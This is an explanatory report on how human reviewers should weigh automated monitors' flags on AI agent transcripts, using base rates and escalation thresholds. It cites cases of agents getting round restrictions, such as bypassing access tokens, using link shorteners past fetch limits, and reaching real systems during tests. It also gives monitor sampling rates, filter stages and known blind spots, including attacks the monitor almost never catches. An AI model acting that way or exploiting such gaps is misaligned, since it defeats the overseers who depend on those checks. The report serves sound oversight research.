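# Calibrating human reliance on automated monitors that flag unsafe AI behaviour

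## What monitors flag and what reviewers decide

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, browsing the web and calling other programs, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. AI developers use agents for much of their own work, including safety research and training new models. Agents sometimes act unsafely by making a mistake, exceeding their instructions, or getting round a restriction that blocks their task. To find these cases, developers run a monitor, an automated system (usually another AI model) that reads the agent's actions and flags those that look unsafe. A human reviewer then dismisses each flag or escalates it, which means passing the case on for investigation or action.

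People need monitors because they cannot read the whole record themselves. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack that involved a swarm of agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and some 1.2 million file fragments. METR gave much of the reading to AI and spent roughly $400,000 on it. METR already knew that something had gone wrong, but agents inside an AI company produce transcripts every day, and most of them are harmless. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls AI monitors the main oversight of these agents.

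### One transcript from action to response

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, lists four kinds of unintended action by the company's Claude agents. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool, and worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee. The real-world impact was minimal. An invented case, based on the last of these, shows how such an action reaches a human reviewer.

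An employee asks an agent to fill a table with figures from several online databases. One database requires an access token, which the agent does not have. The agent writes in its reasoning that an older download address may not check for the token, tries that address, gets the data and completes the table. The software that surrounds the model and executes its commands (the scaffold) logs the employee's request, the agent's written reasoning, every command and every result in a transcript, or trajectory.

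The monitor scores the step in which the agent tried the older address for how unsafe it looks, say 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer set the threshold at 0.6, so the monitor raises a flag. At a score of 0.5, the monitor would have stayed silent, and probably no person would ever have opened the transcript. Silence means only that the monitor examined a case and raised no flag. If the monitor never examined the transcript, its lack of a flag does not count as silence.

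*Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's report on the risks of the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a system in which a second stage filters flags before a person sees them. This stage removes common sources of false alarms, which are flags on harmless cases. It might drop the invented case if the employee had told the agent to use the older address. A summarisation tool then condenses what remains in successive layers and shows the most concerning actions to a researcher.

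That researcher now has a summary along the lines of "agent bypassed token requirement to obtain data", with the transcript behind it, and checks whether the summary is accurate and whether anyone authorised the action. If the summary is accurate and nobody authorised the action, the flag is correct, but the researcher still has to judge whether the matter deserves anyone else's time. At Anthropic, the next step is to report it on the company's internal Slack, where staff weigh how much effort to put into an investigation. They are more likely to assign many people to a major issue, and less likely to pursue a rare failure with no clear path to a serious incident, so the download in this invented example may well go no further than a message that a few colleagues read. An investigation can lead staff to undo the consequences of the action, search for similar actions, patch the monitor or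 the security controls, and change how they train later models.

The reviewer therefore does less, and depends more on others, than the phrase "human oversight" suggests. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define such oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its risks require it. To intervene, they add, a person needs enough understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough control to take it. A reviewer of flags gets that understanding from a summary and a transcript, and exercises that control largely through colleagues.

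### Blocking an action or reading it afterwards

The *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that detection can trigger an automated safeguard or a human review. The invented case went to human review, and the agent had finished its work before anyone looked. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls it offline monitoring when monitors and reviewers examine actions after the agent has executed them. Anthropic calls this asynchronous monitoring, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* has separate sections for asynchronous monitoring and for blocking interventions.

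A blocking monitor must judge an action before it runs. Anthropic built one in the summer of 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspect. It looks for agents that aggressively probe their test environment, try to escape it or unexpectedly obtain internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, who decides afterwards whether the intervention was right and what happens next.

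A false alarm from a blocking monitor immediately halts legitimate work, whereas one from an offline monitor takes up some of a reviewer's time. However, a correct offline flag may arrive too late to prevent the harm. Anthropic justifies reading transcripts afterwards by arguing that staff can reverse the consequences of many harmful actions, or that the damage is small compared with the value of learning that a model misbehaves. This argument is reasonable for a bad edit to a file but weak for leaked data. Offline review also leaves more to human judgement, because a flag changes nothing until somebody acts on it.

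### The OpenAI and Anthropic systems

GovAI knows of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have published information about their offline monitoring. OpenAI described its system for monitoring internal coding agents in March 2026. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was then the company's most powerful model, and it read everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. The more severe cases went to people within 30 minutes. According to the trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had by then run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories. No real conversation had triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which an agent follows a plan to pursue hidden aims. About 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to members of the Safety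 Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team. Many of these conversations came from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour. Even including them, the monitor raised moderate-severity alerts on fewer than one trajectory in 10,000, or a little under 50 a week.

OpenAI has since added more automated steps before human review. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) describes four automated layers that come before human response: activation probes (which read a model's internal numerical states instead of its text), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. A human reviewer is therefore likely to receive a case with an account of it already attached, and has to judge both.

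Anthropic's reviewers are researchers in AI control, the field that designs safeguards meant to work even if the agent is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic therefore estimates how likely a model is to attempt something harmful separately from how likely the attempt is to succeed despite the safeguards. Monitors and reviewers affect the second estimate.

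The April 2026 system had two monitors, both built on Claude Opus 4.6. The output-only monitor read only what the agent wrote, and covered all output with extended reasoning from the most common scaffolds. The fuller monitor also read the material the agent was responding to. It examined 25% of the exchanges in which agents on those scaffolds used tools, much smaller samples of other traffic, and everything the output-only monitor had flagged. In its current version, the fuller monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it examined, and the output-only monitor flagged about 1.2%. The second stage removed 95% of the fuller monitor's flags, so 100,000 examined exchanges would produce about 1,000 flags, of which about 50 would remain. Summarisation reduced the remaining flags to around 30 transcript summaries a week. Across the whole system, researchers read on the order of 50 trajectories a week.

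Readers cannot use these rates to calculate the total traffic from the 50 trajectories. The monitor runs many times over one long transcript, so the 1% is a share of exchanges, while the reviewers count whole trajectories.

Reviewers' load was still about 50 trajectories a week in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's reading of the later document. It gives the same sampling rates but lists a newer model, Opus 4.8, as the fuller monitor. The 1% and 95% figures date from April, and the new model may have changed them. At the end of August, Anthropic also announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. Unless the company added reviewers or tightened the filters, the same small number of reviews now has to cover more traffic.

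A one-off search narrowed down transcripts in the same way on a larger scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during tests. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

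Volumes like these show how many flags reviewers receive, but not what share of those flags are correct (the positive predictive value). Neither company publishes how often its reviewers judge flags correctly.

### When the reviewer follows the monitor and when not

The monitor's verdict on each case it examines is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either follows it or does not. The table shows the four combinations, each of which can occur whether or not the monitor flagged the case.

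| | Reviewer follows the monitor | Reviewer goes against the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor is right** | Escalates a harmful case, or leaves a harmless one alone | Dismisses a sound flag, or pursues a harmless case that drew no flag |
| **Monitor is wrong** | Escalates a harmless case, or overlooks a harmful one that drew no flag | Dismisses a false alarm, or finds a harmful case that the monitor missed |

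Anthropic also runs automated monitors over its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, because an environment that rewards cheating can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. The reviewers were judging training tasks rather than an agent's actions, but their job was much the same.

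The table classifies outcomes, and a reasonable decision can have a bad outcome. A reviewer who escalates a plausible flag has done nothing wrong if the case later proves harmless. Reviewers can be expected to show calibrated reliance, which means following the monitor when, and only when, that gives the better expected result. Overreliance is following a flag, or the lack of one, when the reviewer had reason to do otherwise. Underreliance is disregarding the monitor when following it would have been better. Gaube and colleagues similarly describe appropriate reliance as intervening on erroneous outputs while trusting a system that works well, and they count it among the harder things for oversight to achieve.

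Both failures had names long before anyone monitored AI agents. *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's review of how people work with automated systems in aviation and elsewhere, uses "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. In writing on AI safety, "misuse" usually means a person using AI to do harm, but Parasuraman and Riley's term doesn't require bad intent.

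### Acting on flags and trusting silence

It is tempting to speak of a reviewer's trust in a monitor as one quantity, high or low. In 2004 Joachim Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separated two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the warning sounds. Reliance is refraining from action or precaution while it does not. Meyer's example is a cockpit light that warns a pilot of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. The pilot complies by treating the ice when the light comes on, and relies by not checking for ice while the light is off. (Reliance in this sense is narrower than in "overreliance", which covers flags and silence alike.)

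Trusting a monitor's flags and trusting the absence of a flag are separate habits because different evidence bears on each. A pilot whose ice-warning light often comes on without ice has reason to doubt it when it is on, but those false alarms are no reason to doubt it when it is off. A very sensitive light may even deserve extra confidence when it is off, since it is unlikely to miss real ice. If a light comes on rarely but is always right, the pilot should act every time it comes on and still look for ice when it is off. Similarly, lowering an AI monitor's threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses (harmful cases it doesn't flag), so a reviewer has less reason to trust each flag and more reason to trust the absence of one.

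In the review of AI agents, compliance leaves a record because somebody logs a decision on every flag, but reliance mostly does not. A researcher who reads 50 trajectories a week makes no decision about the transcripts that never arrive, and a team that opens only flagged cases is relying on the monitor for all the rest, whether or not anyone chose to. Anthropic has checked for missed cases in some settings. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training runs and automated behaviour tests, and picked a substantial minority of them at random, by text search or by other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses. That minority gives the company some evidence that, in those settings, it can trust the monitor when it raises no flag.

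## Working out how much a flag or a silence should count

To judge whether a reviewer's reliance on a monitor is calibrated, we need to know how likely a case is to be harmful, given whether the monitor flagged it, and how bad it would be to escalate a harmless case or miss a harmful one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the probability of harm. Comparing how bad the two mistakes are gives the probability above which the reviewer should escalate.

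In a hypothetical example, a monitor examines 100,000 transcripts, 10 of which are harmful. It flags 9 of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

### What a flag is worth

By most standards, a monitor is good if it flags 90% of harmful transcripts (its detection rate) and only 1% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). But if 10 transcripts are harmful and 99,990 are harmless, it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags about 1,000. Only about 0.89% of its flags are correct (its positive predictive value).

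Bayes' rule reaches the same figure through odds, the ratio of harmful to harmless cases:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence turns up in harmful cases divided by how often it turns up in harmless ones. For a flag it is 90% / 1%, or 90. The odds start at 10 to 99,990, which is 1 to 9,999, and the flag shortens them to 1 to 111. Odds of 1 to 111 mean one harmful case in 112, or 0.89%. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, an article about scores that warn hospital staff of a deteriorating patient, gives the rule in probabilities, which in the terms used here reads:

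positive predictive value = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The flag is strong evidence, but harmful transcripts were so rare to begin with that most flags are still wrong. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about software that looks for attackers in computer systems, and argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. For the same problem in medicine, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite a calculation by Germany's public health institute for a Covid test that detects 80% of infections and gives a negative result for 98% of uninfected people. The share of positive results that are correct is 2% if 5 people in 10,000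 have the virus and 82% if 1,000 in 10,000 have it.

Most people get such problems wrong. Hefter and colleagues gave eight of them to 30 physicians and 56 students, and between 65% and 93% answered each incorrectly, often confidently. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students. All eight problems used percentages, and earlier research has repeatedly found that people do better with counts, so a reviewer will probably understand "9 correct flags in about 1,009" better than a detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

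### What silence is worth

The monitor stays silent on 98,991 transcripts, and one of them is harmful. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 10% / 99%, or about 0.1, so it cuts the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 99,000. That chance is low mostly because harmful transcripts were already rare.

Even the tenfold improvement depends on the 90% detection rate. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats detection and false-alarm rates as stable properties of a test, whereas predictive values change with the base rate. According to *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, that stability assumes that only the true status of the case affects the result. This is a poor assumption for AI monitors, because detection depends heavily on the kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic's fuller monitor flagged 100% of one set of synthetic transcripts showing dangerous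 or scheming behaviour, but it flagged about 0% of attacks that used the best strategy a METR tester had devised, so its silence is no evidence that such an attack is absent.

Tests can also overstate the detection rate when an agent checks its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that language models more often failed to report a risky action when it appeared as their own earlier output in the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new context. Developers often test monitors on fixed examples, which would not expose this leniency.

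### What a filter changes

Suppose a filter now re-examines the flags, keeping 80% of the correct ones and 5% of the false ones. (These rates are close to those of Anthropic's second stage, which surfaced four out of five planted transcripts.) Passing the filter has a likelihood ratio of 80% / 5%, or 16, which raises the odds that a flag is correct from 1:111 to about 1:7. The reviewer receives about 57 cases, of which an average of 7.2 (about 13%) are harmful.

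The other 2.8 harmful cases never reach a person. The monitor missed one, and the filter dropped 1.8 that the monitor had caught. The filter dropped only 952 flags in total, so harmful cases are nearly 190 times as common among them as among the silent transcripts. A team with a few spare hours to look for missed cases would do well to start with the dropped flags.

### When to escalate

Let C be the cost of escalating a harmless case, H the loss from dismissing a harmful one, and p the probability that the case is harmful. Dismissing the case costs pH on average, and escalating it costs (1 − p)C. Escalation is therefore the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

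escalate when p > C / (C + H)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces this rule to Pauker and Kassirer, who used it in 1975 to work out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. If missing a case is 50 times as bad as escalating needlessly (H = 50C), the cutoff is 1/51, or about 2%. A reviewer who knows only that the monitor raised a flag should therefore dismiss it, because the probability is 0.89%, but should escalate it if they also know that it survived the filter, which raises the probability to 13%.

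The totals confirm this. Escalating all 1,009 unfiltered flags would waste about 1,000C to save 450C, while escalating all 57 filtered flags would waste 50C to save 360C.

Few teams could put a figure on H. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, avoid the need for one by starting from the probability, p, and calculating (1 − p)/p. This ratio is how many times worse a miss must be than a needless action to justify acting. The reviewer then only has to judge whether the actual ratio in this case is higher or lower.

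| Unread case | Number | Harmful | Probability of harm | Escalate if H is more than about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent transcript | 98,991 | 1 | 0.001% | 99,000C |
| Flag the filter dropped | 952 | 1.8 | 0.19% | 530C |
| Any flag, before filtering | 1,009 | 9 | 0.89% | 110C |
| Flag the filter kept | 57 | 7.2 | 12.6% | 7C |

H covers only the loss that escalation would prevent. If an agent has already leaked data, escalating the case cannot recover the data, though it may prevent the next leak. H and p must also use the same definition of harm, and Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting an outcome in both the probability and the loss. If "harmful" means that the agent broke a restriction, H is the average loss over all such breaches, including the many that do no damage. If it means that damage followed, p is lower and H is higher. Mixing the definitions either counts the chance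 of damage twice or leaves it out.

Reviewers can make a similar mistake by letting the stakes influence their estimate of the probability. Nixon and colleagues suspect this happened in a survey in which clinicians greatly overestimated the probability of several diseases. The clinicians' answers would make sense as decisions about treatment if missing the disease were about 16 to 21 times as bad as treating a healthy patient. A reviewer counts the severity twice by calling a case "probably harmful" because the consequences would be grave, then applying a cutoff that already allows for those consequences.

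### What reading the case adds

Suppose the reviewer now opens the transcript of a filtered case and finds a comment suggesting that the employee knew about the workaround. If such a comment is a fifth as likely to appear in a harmful case as in a harmless one, the odds of harm fall from about 1 to 7 to about 1 to 35, and the probability falls from 13% to 2.8%. The case is very probably harmless, but the reviewer should still escalate it because 2.8% is above the 2% cutoff. To justify dismissal, the evidence would have to be less than about a seventh as likely in a harmful case as in a harmless one.

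Real readings may be much weaker than that. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), an expert carried out AI safety experiments, some honestly and some with deliberate flaws that changed the conclusion. Human auditors then spent 90 minutes on each record, with AI help and the option to run their own experiments. They put the chance of sabotage at 50% or more in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged work and in 17 of 49 audits of honest work. Suspicion from these auditors has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, and a clean verdict has one of about 0.7. A clean verdict of that quality would lower the probability for a filtered flag only from 13% to 9%.

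An expert designed this sabotage to escape notice. An agent that tries a forbidden address leaves a more obvious trace, so a person's review probably counts for more when the misbehaviour is ordinary. Even so, these numbers are a reason not to treat a case as settled just because a person looked at it and found nothing wrong.

A reading is worth the time only if it could change the decision. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio above 2.2 to move an unfiltered flag above the cutoff, or below 0.14 to move a filtered flag below it. Those auditors' verdicts have ratios of 1.6 and 0.7, so neither verdict would change the decision on either kind of flag, and the 90 minutes would be wasted.

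Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, gives a rule for the opposite extreme, a check that always reveals the truth, and credits it to Yang. Checking is better than either following or ignoring an alarm when the alarm's predictive value lies between two bounds, which move further apart as the cost of checking falls. Suppose that reading a transcript always settles the question and costs a tenth as much as a needless escalation. With the other costs as in the example, reading is then the best choice for any case with a probability of harm between 0.2% and 90%. That range includes the unfiltered flags. Dismissing them unread is better than escalating them unread, but reading them is better still if reviewers have the time and the transcripts are clear.

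*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how an AI reviewer handles this kind of choice. Its prompt set the trade-offs so that checking every line of a draft was worthwhile once the error rate exceeded 4.5%. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked either every line or none in almost every review, and it switched between the two close to that threshold.

### When monitor and reviewer make the same mistakes

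Multiplying one likelihood ratio by the next is valid only if the new evidence still separates harmful from harmless cases among those already flagged. Suppose a reviewer of flagged cases judges 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones to be harmful. The reviewer's agreement with a flag then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability of harm from 13% to 56%.

Suppose that half of the false alarms have a cause that also misleads the reviewer, such as an employee authorising the action in a conversation that neither the monitor nor the reviewer can see. The reviewer then agrees with 55% of false alarms (all of that half and a tenth of the rest). The likelihood ratio drops to 1.6, and agreement raises the probability only to 19%. If the reviewer reads only the monitor's summary, agreement may add almost nothing. A joint all-clear loses value in the same way when a harmful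 action looks routine to both.

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose a way to measure how often doctors and a language model used as a second opinion in hospitals are wrong about the same cases. Doctors record their verdicts before they see the model's, and evaluators count the cases in which both are wrong. In a made-up audit of 1,000 cases, the doctors err in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

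This requires a lot of cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a pairing if its errors coincide more than 1.2 times as often as unrelated errors would. At these error rates, an audit of 1,000 cases would have only a 3% chance of showing that a pair with unrelated errors is within that limit, and an audit of 20,000 cases would have a 60% chance. A team that reviews 57 cases a week would need almost seven years to collect 20,000.

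Reviewers may also receive a case that several AI layers have already endorsed, as at OpenAI, but those endorsements are weaker evidence than their number suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models which of two responses was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. The researchers calculate the equivalent number of independent judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.56, the three models together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

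Buying the second monitor from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that models' errors overlap about as much between companies as within one, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different kind of automated judge shared the language models' errors.

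People seem to add more new information. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of research papers raise partly different problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges of clinical notes are especially poor at noticing what a note leaves out. In a separate study, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although they caught only a quarter to a third of each. In the sabotage experiment, one AI model fully identified two flaws that no person had spotted, and people identified one that every AI had missed. But no person or AI fully identified 13 of the 33 flaws. A human reader is therefore worth having as a second source of evidence, though some cases are hard for both people and AI.

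### Working without a known base rate

Every figure so far is based on a rate of 10 harmful transcripts in 100,000. Nobody knows the true rate for real agents, and the probability of harm depends heavily on it. The table shows that probability at three base rates, with the same monitor, filter and reassuring reading as before.

| Harmful transcripts per 100,000 | Unfiltered flag | Filtered flag | Filtered flag after the reassuring reading |
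|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 13% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 8% | 59% | 22% |

With the cutoff at 2%, the reviewer should dismiss all three kinds of case at the lowest base rate and escalate all three at the highest. The ratio of H to C matters just as much. At the original base rate, setting H at 10C raises the cutoff to 9%, and the reassuring reading then justifies dismissal. Setting H at 200C lowers the cutoff to 0.5%, and the reviewer should then escalate even unfiltered flags.

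According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), benchmarks contain far more harmful cases than real traffic does. The share of a monitor's flags that are correct in a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the share that will be correct in deployment.

In principle, a team could estimate the rate of harmful transcripts by reading a random sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates how many checks a team needs to be likely to find at least one failure. If a quarter of all checks would fail, 17 are enough for a 99% chance. Finding rare misbehaviour takes far more checks. If a team reads n random transcripts and finds nothing harmful, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than 22 transcripts in 100,000 are harmful, it would have to read about 13,500 without finding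 a harmful one. At 50 a week, that would take more than five years. An AI could read them in a day, but the estimate would not count any harmful transcripts the AI missed.

Past reviews give a quicker estimate. If reviewers find 7 harmful cases among 57 filtered flags, a filtered flag has about a 12% probability of harm, and the reviewer can apply the escalation rule without knowing the base rate. About 10 cases in the whole traffic would be harmful, because 72% of harmful cases (90% of 80%) are still flagged after both stages. The estimate depends on the reviewers' verdicts being correct, and it leaves out any misbehaviour that the monitor cannot detect.

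It also fails when reviewers see too few of the flags. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week in total. At the base rate in the example, 5,000 to 10,000 of them would be harmful, and reviewers could find at most 50 of those.

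A rough range for the rate of harmful transcripts may be enough to decide whether to escalate. If H is 50C, escalating an unfiltered flag is worthwhile when more than about 22 transcripts in 100,000 are harmful. The break-even rate is 1.4 in 100,000 for a filtered flag, and 7 for a filtered flag after the reassuring reading. A team that is confident the rate is between 2 and 20 in 100,000 can therefore dismiss unread, unfiltered flags and escalate unread, filtered ones.

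Only the case with the reassuring reading is still undecided. For that case, the team should average the rates it considers possible, weighted by how plausible it finds each. If 2 and 20 seem equally likely, the average is 11, which is above 7, so the reviewer should escalate. High rates have the most effect on this average, so a team that is very unsure of its base rate will often have reason to escalate more than its best guess alone would suggest.

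## When false alarms lead reviewers to dismiss sound flags

In the worked example, fewer than one unfiltered flag in a hundred is correct. A reviewer who opens such flags every day learns to expect a harmless case, and may still expect one when a flag is sound. After false alarms, people respond more slowly to later alarms or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz treats the problem as a loss of credibility and asks whether explaining a false alarm can restore it.

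False alarms can make reviewers lose trust in the monitor. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two other ways they do damage. People may have too much work to separate informative alerts from uninformative ones, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. The right fix depends on the cause, since a smaller queue relieves an overloaded reviewer but may do little for one who no longer believes the monitor.

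### Responding as often as the alarms are right

James Bliss and colleagues ran an experiment in 1995 in which 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that most of Bliss's participants responded to roughly the share of alarms that were true, a pattern known as probability matching. Only about 10% answered nearly every alarm when most were true, or ignored nearly every one when most were false.

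Matching looks like a sensible compromise, but it produces more mistakes than a fixed rule. Suppose that 75% of alarms are true, that both kinds of mistake cost the same, and that nothing distinguishes one alarm from another. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers a random 75% of them is right on 56% of occasions by answering a true alarm (0.75 × 0.75) and on 6% by ignoring a false one (0.25 × 0.25), or about 62% in all. If a share p of alarms is true and a person answers a share q of them at random, then:

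share of correct decisions = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

This rises with q when p is above a half, so the best choice is to answer every alarm. If p is below a half, it is best to answer none.

When the two kinds of error have unequal losses, the best choice is still to escalate every flag or dismiss every flag, but the dividing line moves from a half to the cutoff in the escalation rule. For the 57 filtered flags in the example, with H at 50C, the expected loss is about 50C from escalating them all and 360C from dismissing them all. A reviewer who uses matching escalates about seven at random, dismisses 6.3 of the harmful cases on average, and loses about 320C, which is only slightly better than dismissing every flag.

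Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of alarm reliability on 56 students in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm signalled a faulty batch, and 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group. The students could not check the batch. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one. Students came to answer nearly all alarms in the groups where 70% or 90% were true, but only about 16% in the group where 10% were true.

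Individual students responded very differently, even though those averages look like matching. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly all. Similarly, if a team tracks only its average escalation rate, one reviewer who dismisses every flag and another who escalates every flag could look like two moderate reviewers.

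### Being able to check

Unlike those students, a reviewer of AI flags can usually open the transcript. Manzey and colleagues' second experiment gave 80 new participants a similar option, a check that took about eight seconds and always revealed the truth. Participants almost never ignored alarms. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, they checked most of them and made the right decision on 98% of alarms. Checking reduced their output on their other task, ordering chemicals. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were true, participants completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

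Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds changed little. Adding a third task had a larger effect. In the group where 10% of alarms were true, 3 of the 12 participants went back to ignoring over 90% of all alarms. A reviewer with time to read is therefore probably much less likely to dismiss a sound flag than one with a backlog. It is uncertain how far this applies to transcript review, because a transcript takes much longer than 14 seconds to read and may not show whether the flag is sound. The least reliable alarms in these experiments were also right about 11 times as often as an unfiltered flag in the worked example.

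### False alarms compared with misses

To choose a monitor's threshold, a developer needs to know how false alarms and misses each affect the reviewer. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared these effects directly in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report on an experiment they published in a journal the following year. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials.

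One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but sounded falsely 32 times. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

Students with the false-alarm-prone system still acted on 93% of true alarms, compared with 100% for those with the miss-prone system. The effect on speed was larger. They took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.4 seconds in the miss-prone group and 0.9 seconds for students who had no alarm. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students with the false-alarm-prone system were rechecking the gauge before acting. The rechecking did not make them very discriminating, because they also accepted 35% of the false alarms.

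False alarms also made students trust the system less when it was silent. The false-alarm-prone system never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. Yet during these periods they tracked the target less accurately than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Misses also made students trust the system less when it was silent, but did not slow their response to alarms. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to think of the whole system as unreliable.

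Later evidence on this spillover is mixed. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students almost never intervened without an alarm as long as silence was correct at least 86% of the time, however many false alarms they had seen. False alarms are also not always worse than misses. Schuler describes how student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) performed better with four false alarms to every miss than with equal numbers of each. For a reviewer who sees only flagged transcripts, the effect on responses to flags matters more, because that reviewer has nothing like the gauge to check when the monitor is silent.

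### Why 70% is not a pass mark for monitors

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon gathered 35 results from 20 studies that compared people working with and without an automated aid, to find out how reliable an aid must be before it helps. According to Schuler's summary, aids helped more than they hurt when their reliability was above about 70%. Below that, people detected problems less accurately than they would have alone. Reliability explained 41% of the variation in the results, so much of whether an aid helped depended on other factors.

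The figure is a poor standard for AI monitors, mainly because reliability here means the share of all verdicts that are correct. The monitor in the worked example is right about 99% of the time because it leaves nearly all of the 99,990 harmless transcripts unflagged. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.99%. In a laboratory, where problems may occur in half of all trials, an aid cannot score well by never raising an alarm.

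Applying the 70% to the share of flags that are correct would be the opposite mistake. Only 13% of the filtered flags in the example are correct, but with H at 50C each is worth escalating. The comparison with unaided people is also not very meaningful for AI monitoring, since nobody could read 100,000 transcripts unaided. It is more useful to compare how many harmful cases reviewers find with the monitor and how many they would find by spending the same hours on a random sample.

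### Overridden drug alerts in hospitals

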